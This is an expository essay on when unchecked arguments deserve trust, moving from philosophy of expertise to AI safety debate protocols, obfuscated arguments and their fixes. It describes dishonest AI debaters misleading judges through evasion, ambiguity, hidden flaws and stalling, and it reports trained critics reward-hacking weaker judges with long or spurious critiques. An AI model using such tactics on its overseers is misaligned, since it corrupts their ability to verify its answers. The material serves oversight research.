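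Fantl replies that any true conditional can be misapplied. "If a gun is empty, it is safe to shoot" is true, even though someone who wrongly thinks a gun is empty may kill a person. He also says the book isn't a complete guide to what to believe, because it doesn't tell people when they have knowledge.

But the gun example works against him as practical advice. Shooting instructors teach people to treat every gun as loaded because people are too often wrong about which guns are empty. A rule for readers likewise has to allow for how often they wrongly think they know something.

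McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, mostly does not challenge this part of the book. She agrees that people rarely have to approach a claim they know to be false with a willingness to be persuaded. She disputes Fantl's further view that they should often not discuss it at all, since they would have to either pretend to have an open mind or put the other person off. McCormick imagines a friend who has lost his job, spent months at home and taken up the QAnon conspiracy theory. She thinks one can listen to him and try to understand how he came to believe it, without deceiving him or having any chance of being converted. Fantl agrees that some people can do this, but thinks it takes unusual charm.

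### Doubting one's own reasoning

Fantl's novice discounts an argument because she doubts her ability to judge it. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that everyone has reason for such doubts, even about proofs. People make mistakes in applying even the certain rules of mathematics, so anyone who finishes a proof should also consider how often they make such mistakes. Hume observed that no mathematician fully trusts a result when he first discovers it. His confidence grows each time he goes over the proof and more when his friends approve of it, and it is greatest when scholars generally accept it.

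Hume then argued that a person's estimate of her own reliability also comes from fallible reasoning, which needs its own check, and so on without end. He thought that each check must reduce her confidence until none was left, and that people keep believing things only because it is in their nature.

The endless series of doubts need not have that effect. A bookkeeper who thinks she gets one sum in a hundred wrong may doubt that figure, but the true rate could be lower as well as higher, so her best estimate can stay at one in a hundred. Hume's first step, that she should allow for her own mistakes, doesn't depend on the rest of his argument.

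Philosophers now discuss this first step as a question about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about one's evidence or about how well one is reasoning. In an example by David Christensen that Fantl discusses, a woman solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80% of people nearly always wrong about such puzzles and has no effect on the other 20%. The drug has not affected her, and her answer does follow from the facts of the puzzle. Christensen still thinks she should become much less confident. On those figures, only about one in five people who had taken the drug and felt as sure as she did would be right.

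Roger White objects that Christensen's subject did reason correctly, and that this should count for something. Fantl doesn't need to settle that dispute, because his novices lack training and have not reasoned competently about the argument, so they have even more reason than she does to set its details aside.

The blogger Scott Alexander reached a similar position from experience, which he described in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around supposed cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he found the rebuttals obviously right, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks. Each seemed to have practically proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most had to be false. Alexander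 concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should accept what professors of archaeology said.

His reason is Bayesian. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence for its conclusion, and he should keep believing what he believed before. By trying several incompatible theories, he had in effect tested how often he could detect a false argument, and found that he almost never could. He doesn't recommend this attitude on every subject, and says he still trusts his own reasoning in most cases. He thinks people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

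### The reader with no view of her own

The woman with the 40 steps can't make Moore's reply, because she isn't more certain of some other answer than she is of the steps. But she could test her answer another way, for instance by substituting it back into the original equation. If it failed, she could make Moore's reply and reject the derivation without finding the bad step.

Fantl's protection for novices doesn't help her either, since she has no knowledge to protect, but his reason for it still applies. Fantl says that if a reader wouldn't be surprised to be misled by a certain kind of argument, an argument of that kind can't by itself give her knowledge of its conclusion. His example is a student in her first advanced mathematics class who follows the professor's proof but isn't yet at ease with its rules of inference. She can come to know that the theorem is true from the professor's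 word and perhaps a textbook, but not from the proof or from finding no fault in it.

A derivation from an AI model often comes with nothing that plays the professor's part. The 28 steps that the woman checked still give her some evidence, because she could judge them. The other 12 look fine to her, but they probably would even if they were wrong. Christensen's and Alexander's arguments apply to her directly, and so does the first step of Hume's. She should set aside how convincing those 12 steps seem and rely on whatever else she knows, such as how often the model gets problems of this kind right.

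None of this entitles her to reject the answer. An argument's being too hard for her to assess is not evidence that its conclusion is false, so if she has nothing else to go on, she should suspend judgment. If she accepts the answer anyway, she can't later use Fantl's principle to dismiss criticism of it, because she never knew it was true.

In *Experts*, Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a reader who has no opinion she can rely on and must choose between two experts who disagree. She can't judge most of what they say, because only people in the field can tell whether it is true. She will therefore struggle to get what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires good reason to accept the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. She may still get indirect justification from how the experts argue. If one offers an answer to every point the other makes, and the other never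 manages to reply, she can infer that the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman stresses that this sign isn't conclusive. Quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign still, because speakers can learn them.

She can also ask which side other experts agree with, how people who assess experts rate the two of them, what interests and biases each has, and how often each has been right before. Goldman warns against just counting the experts on each side. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right.

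Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's criteria don't help a reader who is really at a loss. A well-prepared debater will beat a genuine expert who isn't good at debating. To know whether experts agree for good reasons, the reader would have to know how much they ought to rely on one another, which differs from field to field. In a lasting dispute, each side accuses the other of bias and disputes its record. Levy accepts that people use the criteria, but he thinks this only extends the trust they already have, so people who start out trusting the wrong sources will come to trust more of them.

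Levy's objection to judging by debating skill is serious for any judge who watches two AIs argue, especially if training has rewarded them for winning. In a consultancy, the judge can't even compare debating skill, because nobody replies to the AI. A track record is more promising. Levy's main examples are public controversies such as climate change, in which some participants work to confuse outsiders about who has been right. There is much less room for such confusion when a model answers problems whose solutions are already known. But Levy also points out that a visible success may show little. If a mechanic replaces a car's brake pads and the brakes then work, the driver learns that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

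## Obfuscated arguments: flaws that neither debater can locate

In a debate, an opponent who understands the subject also looks for errors, so how much the judge learns when nobody finds one depends largely on the opponent's skill. The 2018 guarantee assumed a perfect opponent. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI began testing debate with people in all the roles. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and worked out remedies for most of them, but not for long arguments whose flaws the honest debater could not find.

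### The physics debates

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues wanted rules that would let a layperson reward experts for right answers. In *Writeup*, their account of the work in late 2019, they point out that a physicist paid according to how good his answers look to a layperson has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. They took questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts.

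One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a worse one. Judges were supposed to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. At first the debaters took turns writing short statements, and workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, but the debates remained unreliable even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

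One reason was that a dishonest debater could evade an awkward question by ignoring it, pretending not to understand it, or answering with another question, and the judge lost track of which objections were still open. The team responded with a stricter format. Each debater makes a few explicit claims, the other objects to particular ones, and the next round covers only one disputed claim. This repeats, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

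Debaters could still mislead through framing after that change. A debater could make several true claims that together suggested a false answer, and once the debate moved down to one of them, the honest debater had no false claim to attack. The researchers therefore also let the debate move to whether the claims, taken together, support the answer.

Ambiguity caused more trouble. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it does not follow that the water spills over. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater switched between the two meanings, depending on which half of the argument was under attack. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions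 a copy of the debater saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy doesn't know which half the opponent will attack. If it sticks to one meaning, the opponent attacks the half which that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team tried to imitate this by replaying parts of a debate or having a teammate answer.)

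In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Elizabeth Barnes explained that a debater could give up a small part of their score to choose which claim to debate next. An honest debater who has seen a mistake can do this several times, because the debate will end at that mistake and the win will make up for the lost points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to reach and just loses points.

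All these rules help an honest debater show the judge a flaw the debater has already found, but they don't help a debater who knows there is a flaw and doesn't know where it is.

### Sure of a mistake, unable to find it

Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, it squirts equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, and so a longer jet. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't identify the flaw.

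Much like a reader of Zeno, she had strong independent grounds for rejecting a conclusion whose argument she couldn't fault. The judge didn't understand the physics as well as she did. Under the rules at the time, as Barnes and colleagues describe them, if one debater couldn't show a flaw in the other's argument, everyone was to assume that the argument was correct. This is the no-flaw rule, except that the opponent searches for the flaw. The judge could instead have weighed the perpetual-motion argument against the Bernoulli argument as a whole, but the researchers didn't want to rely on that because they expected it to work badly on subjects the judge doesn't understand. They wanted each debate to come down to one small claim that the judge could check.

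By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that this was a general problem. In *Debate update*, they call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the argument fails. A few bad steps make it invalid, and it is so large that any simple search would probably miss them. The honest debater's best response is to say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. An evasive or ambiguous debater hides a flaw from the judge, but the flaw in an obfuscated argument is also hidden from both debaters.

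In the prime-counting debate described earlier, Bob exposed a false total in about 20 rounds because he could identify a wrong half-count at every split. If he had to guess each time, and only one of the million or so claims at the bottom were wrong, his chance of ending at that claim would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. Even if a thousand of the claims were wrong, his chance of ending at one of them would be only about one in a thousand. Barnes and colleagues noted that each blind choice puts about half of the remaining errors out of reach, so a debate with many more rounds than it takes to halve the errors down to one will probably end at a true claim.

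### Two claims about RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Anyone with a computer can still show that it isn't prime, because some tests detect this without finding a factor. For instance, if n is an odd prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so we know that 15 is not prime without having to find its factors, 3 and 5.

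Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest one says that it does, reports the result of such a test, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest one says that it doesn't, picks some number X, and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

If both are true, there is no such factor. The test has shown that factors exist, so the honest debater knows that at least one of the claims is false, but not which. Someone who always knew which claim to attack could keep halving the range in which the smaller factor lies and would find it after about a thousand rounds. So the honest debater could reliably point to the flaw only if they could factor RSA-2048.

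The dishonest debater can likewise say that one of the steps in the proof that the test is reliable must be wrong, though it's hard to say which. If the judge asks for more detail, each side breaks its claims into smaller ones and says that each of the other's claims has a small chance of being false. Any step she checks in the honest argument will be right, and so, almost certainly, will any step she checks in the dishonest one. So if she checks a few steps at random and finds nothing wrong, she learns very little about which side is right.

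### Honest arguments are long too

The researchers also built obfuscated physics arguments about a floating iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the mistakes except by checking every claim. They then looked for a feature that would identify such arguments.

An honest expert often has to argue for an answer differently from how they reached it. They may have used shortcuts learned from experience, which a layperson can't check, so they have to either justify each shortcut or give the full reasoning without it. So if an argument isn't the reason anyone had for believing its conclusion, that is only a possible sign that the argument is obfuscated.

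Another was that obfuscated arguments are long and conjunctive, so one error can invalidate them. Honest arguments turned out to be long and fairly conjunctive too. Barnes and Christiano show parts of two honest argument trees, in which each claim rests on the claims below it. Each tree already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two sides hardly disagreed about the claims at the bottom, where the judge decides. Their widest disagreement was over a claim that one side gave a probability of about 100% and the other 96%.

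A gap that small is enough for the dishonest debater. If 30 independent claims are each 96% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is only 29%. The dishonest debater can therefore admit that every claim is probably right and still maintain that the argument as a whole probably fails. The judge sees only one of the claims and has to decide whether it is certain or merely very likely. She often needs to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano call probably unreasonable. Someone who has just learned what displacement means can rarely be that sure of a statement about buoyancy, even if it is true.

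Another honest argument tree, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims by the time a single branch reached the bottom. The honest side would still probably have lost if the debate had focused on one particular claim. It would have had to rework that part of the argument to cover every force on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

The judge therefore faces a dilemma when a debater says, "There is a mistake in there somewhere, but I can't find it." If she ignores such complaints, she will accept obfuscated arguments, which lowers d. If she acts on them, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by complaining, which raises f. Either way, an argument's survival is weaker evidence for its conclusion.

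### Would a flaw have come to light?

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater has a good reply. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and finding a mistake in a short proof is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number, so the other side should have been able to point out any mistake. The failure to find a flaw is therefore good evidence for the honest argument but almost none for the dishonest one. This reply directly defends premise 2 of the no-flaw rule, that a search would probably have found any error that mattered.

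Barnes and Christiano accept the reply and don't expect this example to defeat debate. They count an obfuscated argument as a problem only when the honest debater can't convince the judge that the other side could have demonstrated a flaw in an honest argument. They think this will often happen. A flaw in the honest argument might have been hard to find, or the honest debater might not know whether it would have been. The debater might also know only from having seen many similar problems, which a layperson can't check.

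They also mention that people have believed incorrect proofs for years. A famous case is Alfred Kempe's proof of 1879 that four colours are enough for any map. It stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the error. Mathematicians in the 1880s could have said, quite reasonably, that somebody would have noticed a mistake by then. (The theorem is true, but the proof that finally established it came in 1976.)

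Barnes gave Filan an example of how the reply depends on the subject. She might find a complicated argument about mechanics fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but she would have no idea what a reasonable argument about quantum physics looks like. A reader of *Debate update* suggested letting the two sides debate whether an argument is obfuscated. The answer was that this was the obvious next step, but that an expert's suspicion may amount to a feeling that one approach is messy and another clean, which is hard to defend in a debate.

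Another reader suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each can quote the other's unsupported sentences. This works only if the arguments are short enough to write out, whereas debate was attractive because the judge could trust a vast argument after following one path through it.

It is still unclear how often obfuscation would succeed. Barnes told Filan that the team "haven't robustly experimentally shown" that a debater can obfuscate successfully. They had written a number of obfuscated arguments and, after looking them over, judged that someone with practice could get good at it, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The RSA-2048 example shows that an honest debater can know an argument is wrong without being able to say where. But the claim that a dishonest debater can bring this about on ordinary questions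 without the judge noticing rests on the opinion of a few people who tried it on a handful of physics puzzles.

### Which arguments remain trustworthy

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters can't be relied on to know where the flaws are, the judge can trust an argument only when checking it at random places would be likely to expose a flaw. The argument may be small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion is right unless many steps are wrong. The earlier spot-check calculations support the same conclusion.

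This is much weaker than the 2018 theorem, in which two debaters with unlimited computing power let a simple judge program handle everything in PSPACE. For debaters with realistic computing power, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at MA, the class of problems where a "yes" has a proof short enough to write out for a checker that may also make random choices. That is close to NP, the class a judge could already handle with a single AI and no opponent. They still think debate may let people verify arguments too big to check unaided, as long as the arguments are small compared with the computing power used to train the debaters. But a developer with enough computing power to check that many steps could instead have both sides write out their whole arguments, then check them with a model trained to imitate a human checker.

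They also believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that small or that robust. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it in which a layperson can verify every step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, accept this limitation and propose rules that reject a true claim if small errors would upset every argument the debater can feasibly give for it.

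### Objections that take too long to answer

A dishonest debater can also exploit length against an opponent who knows all the answers. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied a simple model in which the world is a long list of facts. Both debaters know every fact and take turns truthfully revealing one. The judge updates her beliefs correctly after each, but she will hear only a fixed number.

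They show that a debater can stall. In one of their examples, one fact seems to rule out the right answer, but a second fact removes the difficulty. Both facts are unlikely, so the judge has no reason to consider either before the debate. When the dishonest debater reveals the first, the judge's estimate that the answer is right drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to restore it. If the explanation involves several facts, answering one objection takes several turns. Suppose each side has six turns and each objection takes two to answer. After six objections, the honest debater has answered three, and the judge relies on her impression of the other three.

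Some questions are also unfair to one side. To prove that every item on a list is true, an honest debater may have to establish each one, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. With other questions, such as whether an even or an odd number of the items are true, the judge may learn nothing about the answer until she hears about the last item. Both kinds of question may need as many rounds of debate as there are relevant facts, and a debate that is even one round short can give a badly wrong result.

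In this model, the honest debater would win with more time, because they know the answer to every objection. With an obfuscated argument, extra time helps only if it is enough to check a large part of the argument. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. This test would not obviously reveal an obfuscated argument, because the flaw is equally hard to find whoever speaks last.

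### Evidence from AI debaters

There is little evidence so far that AI models win debates with obfuscated arguments. The failures reported from training are cruder. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In early runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. A limit of up to 150 words on each critique stopped this. Kenton and colleagues add that the critic in a similar experiment by Wells and others learned to win with spurious criticisms. In both experiments the critics won by persuading the judge to reject correct solutions, which is closer to the stalling that Kovařík and Carey described than to an argument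 with a hidden flaw.

Obfuscation had little chance to occur in either experiment, because the problems had short, definite answers and the debates consisted of a solution and a few turns of criticism and reply. Barnes and Christiano were worried about arguments too large for either side to search. Rules designed to prevent obfuscation have also had little testing. Guan and Hou describe their 2026 experiment in *When Debate Fails* as the first end-to-end trial of prover-estimator debate with trained language models.

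Obfuscation would also be easy to miss in an experiment's results because it would appear only as a wrong answer that the judge accepted. The judge might have accepted the same answer because the critic believed it, or because the critic found the error but failed to explain it. To call the argument obfuscated, a researcher would need evidence that the critic knew the answer was wrong but couldn't find the error. Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers, which doesn't distinguish these cases.

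## Debate rules that count an unlocated flaw against the argument

Under the rules that Barnes and Christiano started from, a debater lost if they were sure an argument contained a mistake but couldn't say where. Theorists have since proposed several ways to let that debater win. One requires the other side to write out its full argument, so that an opponent who reads all of it will find any mistake. Others hold the debater who made an argument responsible for doubts that nobody can trace to a specific mistake, or disqualify arguments in which a single mistake would be easy to hide. Each proposal comes with a theorem about when a judge can trust the result, but each also rejects some true conclusions.

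### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, considered how to train a model to draft laws and contracts. A misplaced comma in either can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but no expert can read an entire contract each time the model is graded. In the simplest version of their rules, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of her work. The other, Bob, reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, and her verdict decides the debate.

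Alice can't win with an obfuscated argument here, because Bob can check her steps one at a time, just as she had to write them, and will find any that is wrong. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the work itself takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the document is.

Some steps may be matters of opinion. Suppose a researcher wants to pool all the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, except those with clearly flawed methods. When Alice leaves out a study, she has to state how likely a person is to agree that it is flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find it flawed is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if small errors in such percentages can't add up to a large error in the final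 answer.

After training, users no longer consult a human. They trust Alice's output unless Bob points out a flaw. This is the no-flaw rule again, but its second premise has better support than usual because Bob has gone through every step and was trained with rewards for finding errors.

The drawback is that Alice must produce an argument that a person could, with enough patience, check from beginning to end. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this requirement for software, where the model would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, debaters spell out only the branch of the argument they disagree about.

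The judge has very little to read in such a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of bits she needs to read the Debate Query Complexity. Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a computation, and Bob gives the number of one gate he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, its two inputs and Alice's value for its output. If the computation has s gates, she reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million gates. She can't do much better, because she must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of a question. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They show that the judge's reading time need not be an obstacle if somebody can find the wrong gate.

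### Spreading an error across the proof

Computer scientists can also check a long proof without an opponent's help while reading very little of it. They first rewrite it as a probabilistically checkable proof, using a redundant code in which any attempt to prove a false statement produces errors in many places. The PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that any ordinary proof can be rewritten this way. A reader who then looks at just three randomly chosen bits has a real chance of noticing that a proof is bad. To be 99% sure, she has to read more bits, but the number does not grow with the length of the proof.

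This would work for the woman with the 40-step derivation if she had a completely formal statement of her problem and a model that would encode the proof. It doesn't work for contracts, because the encoding requires exact rules for what counts as a correct step, and nobody has such rules for whether a clause is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as a black box, which one can query but not look inside. They point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a black box.

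Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why some of these computations are so hard to check. Suppose a computation queries the black box a thousand times, and one wrong answer would change the result. If the answers follow no pattern, the judge can't infer any of them from the others, so she has to check all thousand.

If the result would survive changes to a small share of the answers, a judge can check a random sample. Chen and colleagues show that a single AI can then convince her without a debate. If changing the result requires changing more than 1% of the answers, she has to ask roughly a constant multiple of 100 questions, however many answers there are. Chen and colleagues see this as an advantage over debate, which they think assumes that two AIs are equally able, that both have the right incentives to argue, and that one of them is truthful.

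They also suggest making fragile tasks more robust through redundancy, such as putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This helps against careless answers, but less against a liar. If each question in the thousand-question computation goes to a hundred people, a liar who wants to reverse one majority has to alter only about 50 of the 100,000 replies. One random check would hit an altered reply about one time in 2,000, compared with one in 1,000 when each question is asked once.

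### Making the prover find the error in the doubts

Prover-estimator debate keeps the branching structure of the 2018 proposal but changes what the debaters have to do. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, never has to name a false claim. He only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small payment in proportion to the probability he gives her answer.
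2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits her claim into subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it.
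5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and her verdict replaces Bob's new estimate in step 4.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise from round to round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims. She and Bob both know that exactly one subclaim is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of zero. He then says that one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is therefore 90% likely to be true, but there is no chance that all ten are, so his estimates are consistent and Alice gains nothing in step 4.

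She now has to pick a subclaim and say whether 90% is too high or too low. If she says it is too low and the human judges the subclaim next, she gains 0.1 when it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gains nothing, and she would do no better by saying 90% is too high. She also missed the reward in step 1, because Bob gave her answer no chance of being right. An honest prover would have earned that reward, so she did worse by obfuscating.

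In the dispute over RSA-2048, an honest estimator could divide his uncertainty among all the ranges of numbers. His opponent would need to know where the factors were to show that he had divided it badly.

Soundness, one of the two halves of the theorem about these rules, limits what a dishonest prover can gain. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can limit her average reward to roughly the honest reward multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she answers 80% correctly, she earns on average at most about 80% of the honest reward. Bob needs more computing power than Alice to do this, but not vastly more if she splits each claim into only a few parts. The computing power he needs rises steeply with the number of parts, and with ten parts, one factor in the formula is about a billion.

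The proof constructs Bob by starting him with equal probabilities for everything and adjusting them whenever Alice can predict which way he is wrong. After a limited number of adjustments, she no longer can. But each adjustment uses the true answers, so the procedure can't work on questions whose answers are unknown. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

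Completeness protects an honest prover. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she earns at least the honest reward on average, whatever Bob does.

### Which true arguments lose

An argument is stable if its conclusion still holds despite small errors in its subclaims. More precisely, it is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs ten subclaims to all be true has a ρ of 10, so if each subclaim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion could have a 10% chance of being wrong.

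Alice needs stability because Bob can also spread false doubt across her subclaims. Suppose all ten of her subclaims are true, but Bob again insists that one of them is false. Alice can call any of his 90% estimates too low, but she gains only 0.1, even though he was completely wrong about the original claim. If she then splits that subclaim into ten more, he can spread his error over those and be off by only one percentage point on each. After six rounds, he is off by only one in a million on each subclaim. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, which is meant to make up for Alice's smaller gains. But if the designers set ρ at 4 and Bob's error shrinks tenfold each time, the amount she can gain still shrinks every round.

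The rules therefore reject a true claim when every argument Alice can find for it is unstable. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, they must do so because they can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. Alice needs only one stable argument, even if all her others are unstable. For example, a programmer who can't defend each line of her code might instead offer many tests, none of which matters much on its own.

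These rules are most clearly unsuited to mathematical proofs, since one false lemma can invalidate a whole proof. The paper suggests leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It isn't clear how many important questions can be separated this way.

The guarantee is also limited to average rewards over many questions, which are what training requires. It does not ensure that a judge can tell from one debate whether the answer is right.

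### An error in the theorem itself

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* first appeared in 2025, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras. The July 2026 version adds Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun as coauthors, who had found an error in the main theorem and repaired it.

The error came from the first version's definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. The two can differ widely, as they do in Bob's tactic with the ten subclaims. Each subclaim is 90% likely to be true on its own, but given that the first nine are true, the tenth is certainly false. A definition that considers only small changes in conditional probabilities leaves out this way of spreading doubt.

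Readers who found no errors in the 2025 proof faced the question of whether that justified trusting its conclusion. The proof came from specialists and concerned how to keep flawed arguments from winning. Its own flaw was in a definition, which a reader checking the steps one by one might easily have accepted. A theorem of the same kind does hold with the new definition, so readers who trusted the proof would have been roughly right about the general idea but wrong about the exact statement.

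In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues used Lean to formalize their main theorem about debates with uncertain human judgements, mainly to learn the language. They advise readers to trust the numerical constants in the computer-checked Lean version if in doubt. The acknowledgments of the 2026 version thank Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Two thirds of the papers, or 50 out of 99

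The three who repaired the theorem also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler set of rules. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI agent doing social science. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept her claim if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice lists 66 as supporting the assumption. If most of the 99 don't support it, then at most 49 do, so she must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has a more than one in four chance of picking a misdescribed one, even if he has no idea which ones they are.

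Suppose she lists 50 of the 99. One misdescribed paper would reverse the majority. If Bob checked one paper at random, he would find the error only one time in 50, and he would have to check all 50 to be certain. The rules let him object instead that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he is right, Alice loses immediately, even if she has described every paper correctly.

For arguments that aren't simple votes, Bob weights the subclaims so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the argument's sensitivity, which equals the ρ in the definition of stability. If Bob draws a subclaim at random in proportion to these minimal weights, his chance of drawing a false one is at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion is false.

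| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Sensitivity (ρ) | Chance that one draw finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 papers agree | 41 | 2.2 | at least 46% |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 664 facts, all needed | 1 | 664 | at least 0.15% |

Deciding whether a given paper is correct may need its own argument, so the debate continues downwards until it reaches a claim that a person can judge. Suppose it goes down d levels (d is no longer the detection rate) and each claim splits into q subclaims. Checking everything would mean judging q^d claims at the bottom. A single debate ends at a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so Bob can expect to catch a lie after about ρ^d debates. With three levels, 99 subclaims at each split and a ρ of 4, that is about 64 debates, compared with 970,299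 claims to judge if he checked everything.

A judge can put these figures into Bayes' theorem. An honest Alice with a low-sensitivity argument never loses. A dishonest one loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. The rules guarantee this minimum, so here the judge doesn't have to guess her own detection rate. If Alice wins a single debate, a judge who began at even odds should be only 50.4% confident in her answer. If Alice wins 300 in a row, the judge can be 99% confident.

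These rules also give stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. The result holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob can follow the same procedure against any opponent, whereas a good estimator has to adapt to the particular Alice he faces. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more reliable.

They also prove that no other rules could do much better while human judgement remains a black box. Suppose the judge has an honest Bob and both can see the whole tree of claims. However they spread their questions over the claims at the bottom, there is some set of errors that would reverse the conclusion and that their questions will probably miss. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, the judge and Bob need at least 0.9ρ^d questions to be right 95% of the time, which is 58 in the example with 64.

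A conjunctive argument's sensitivity equals the number of its steps, so ρ^d is the same as q^d, and the judge and her honest helper save almost no work compared with checking everything. Barnes and Christiano reached much the same view in 2020, based on a few physics puzzles. Li and colleagues write that researchers would have to stop treating human judgement as a black box to get past this limit. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement as the strongest known proof methods require.

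### When the human makes the mistake

In all these theorems, the human's answer to the last small question counts as the truth. Random disagreement among raters does little harm, as the caffeine example showed, but a mistake that most people share may do more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether their results could be extended to a judge who is simply wrong about some questions.

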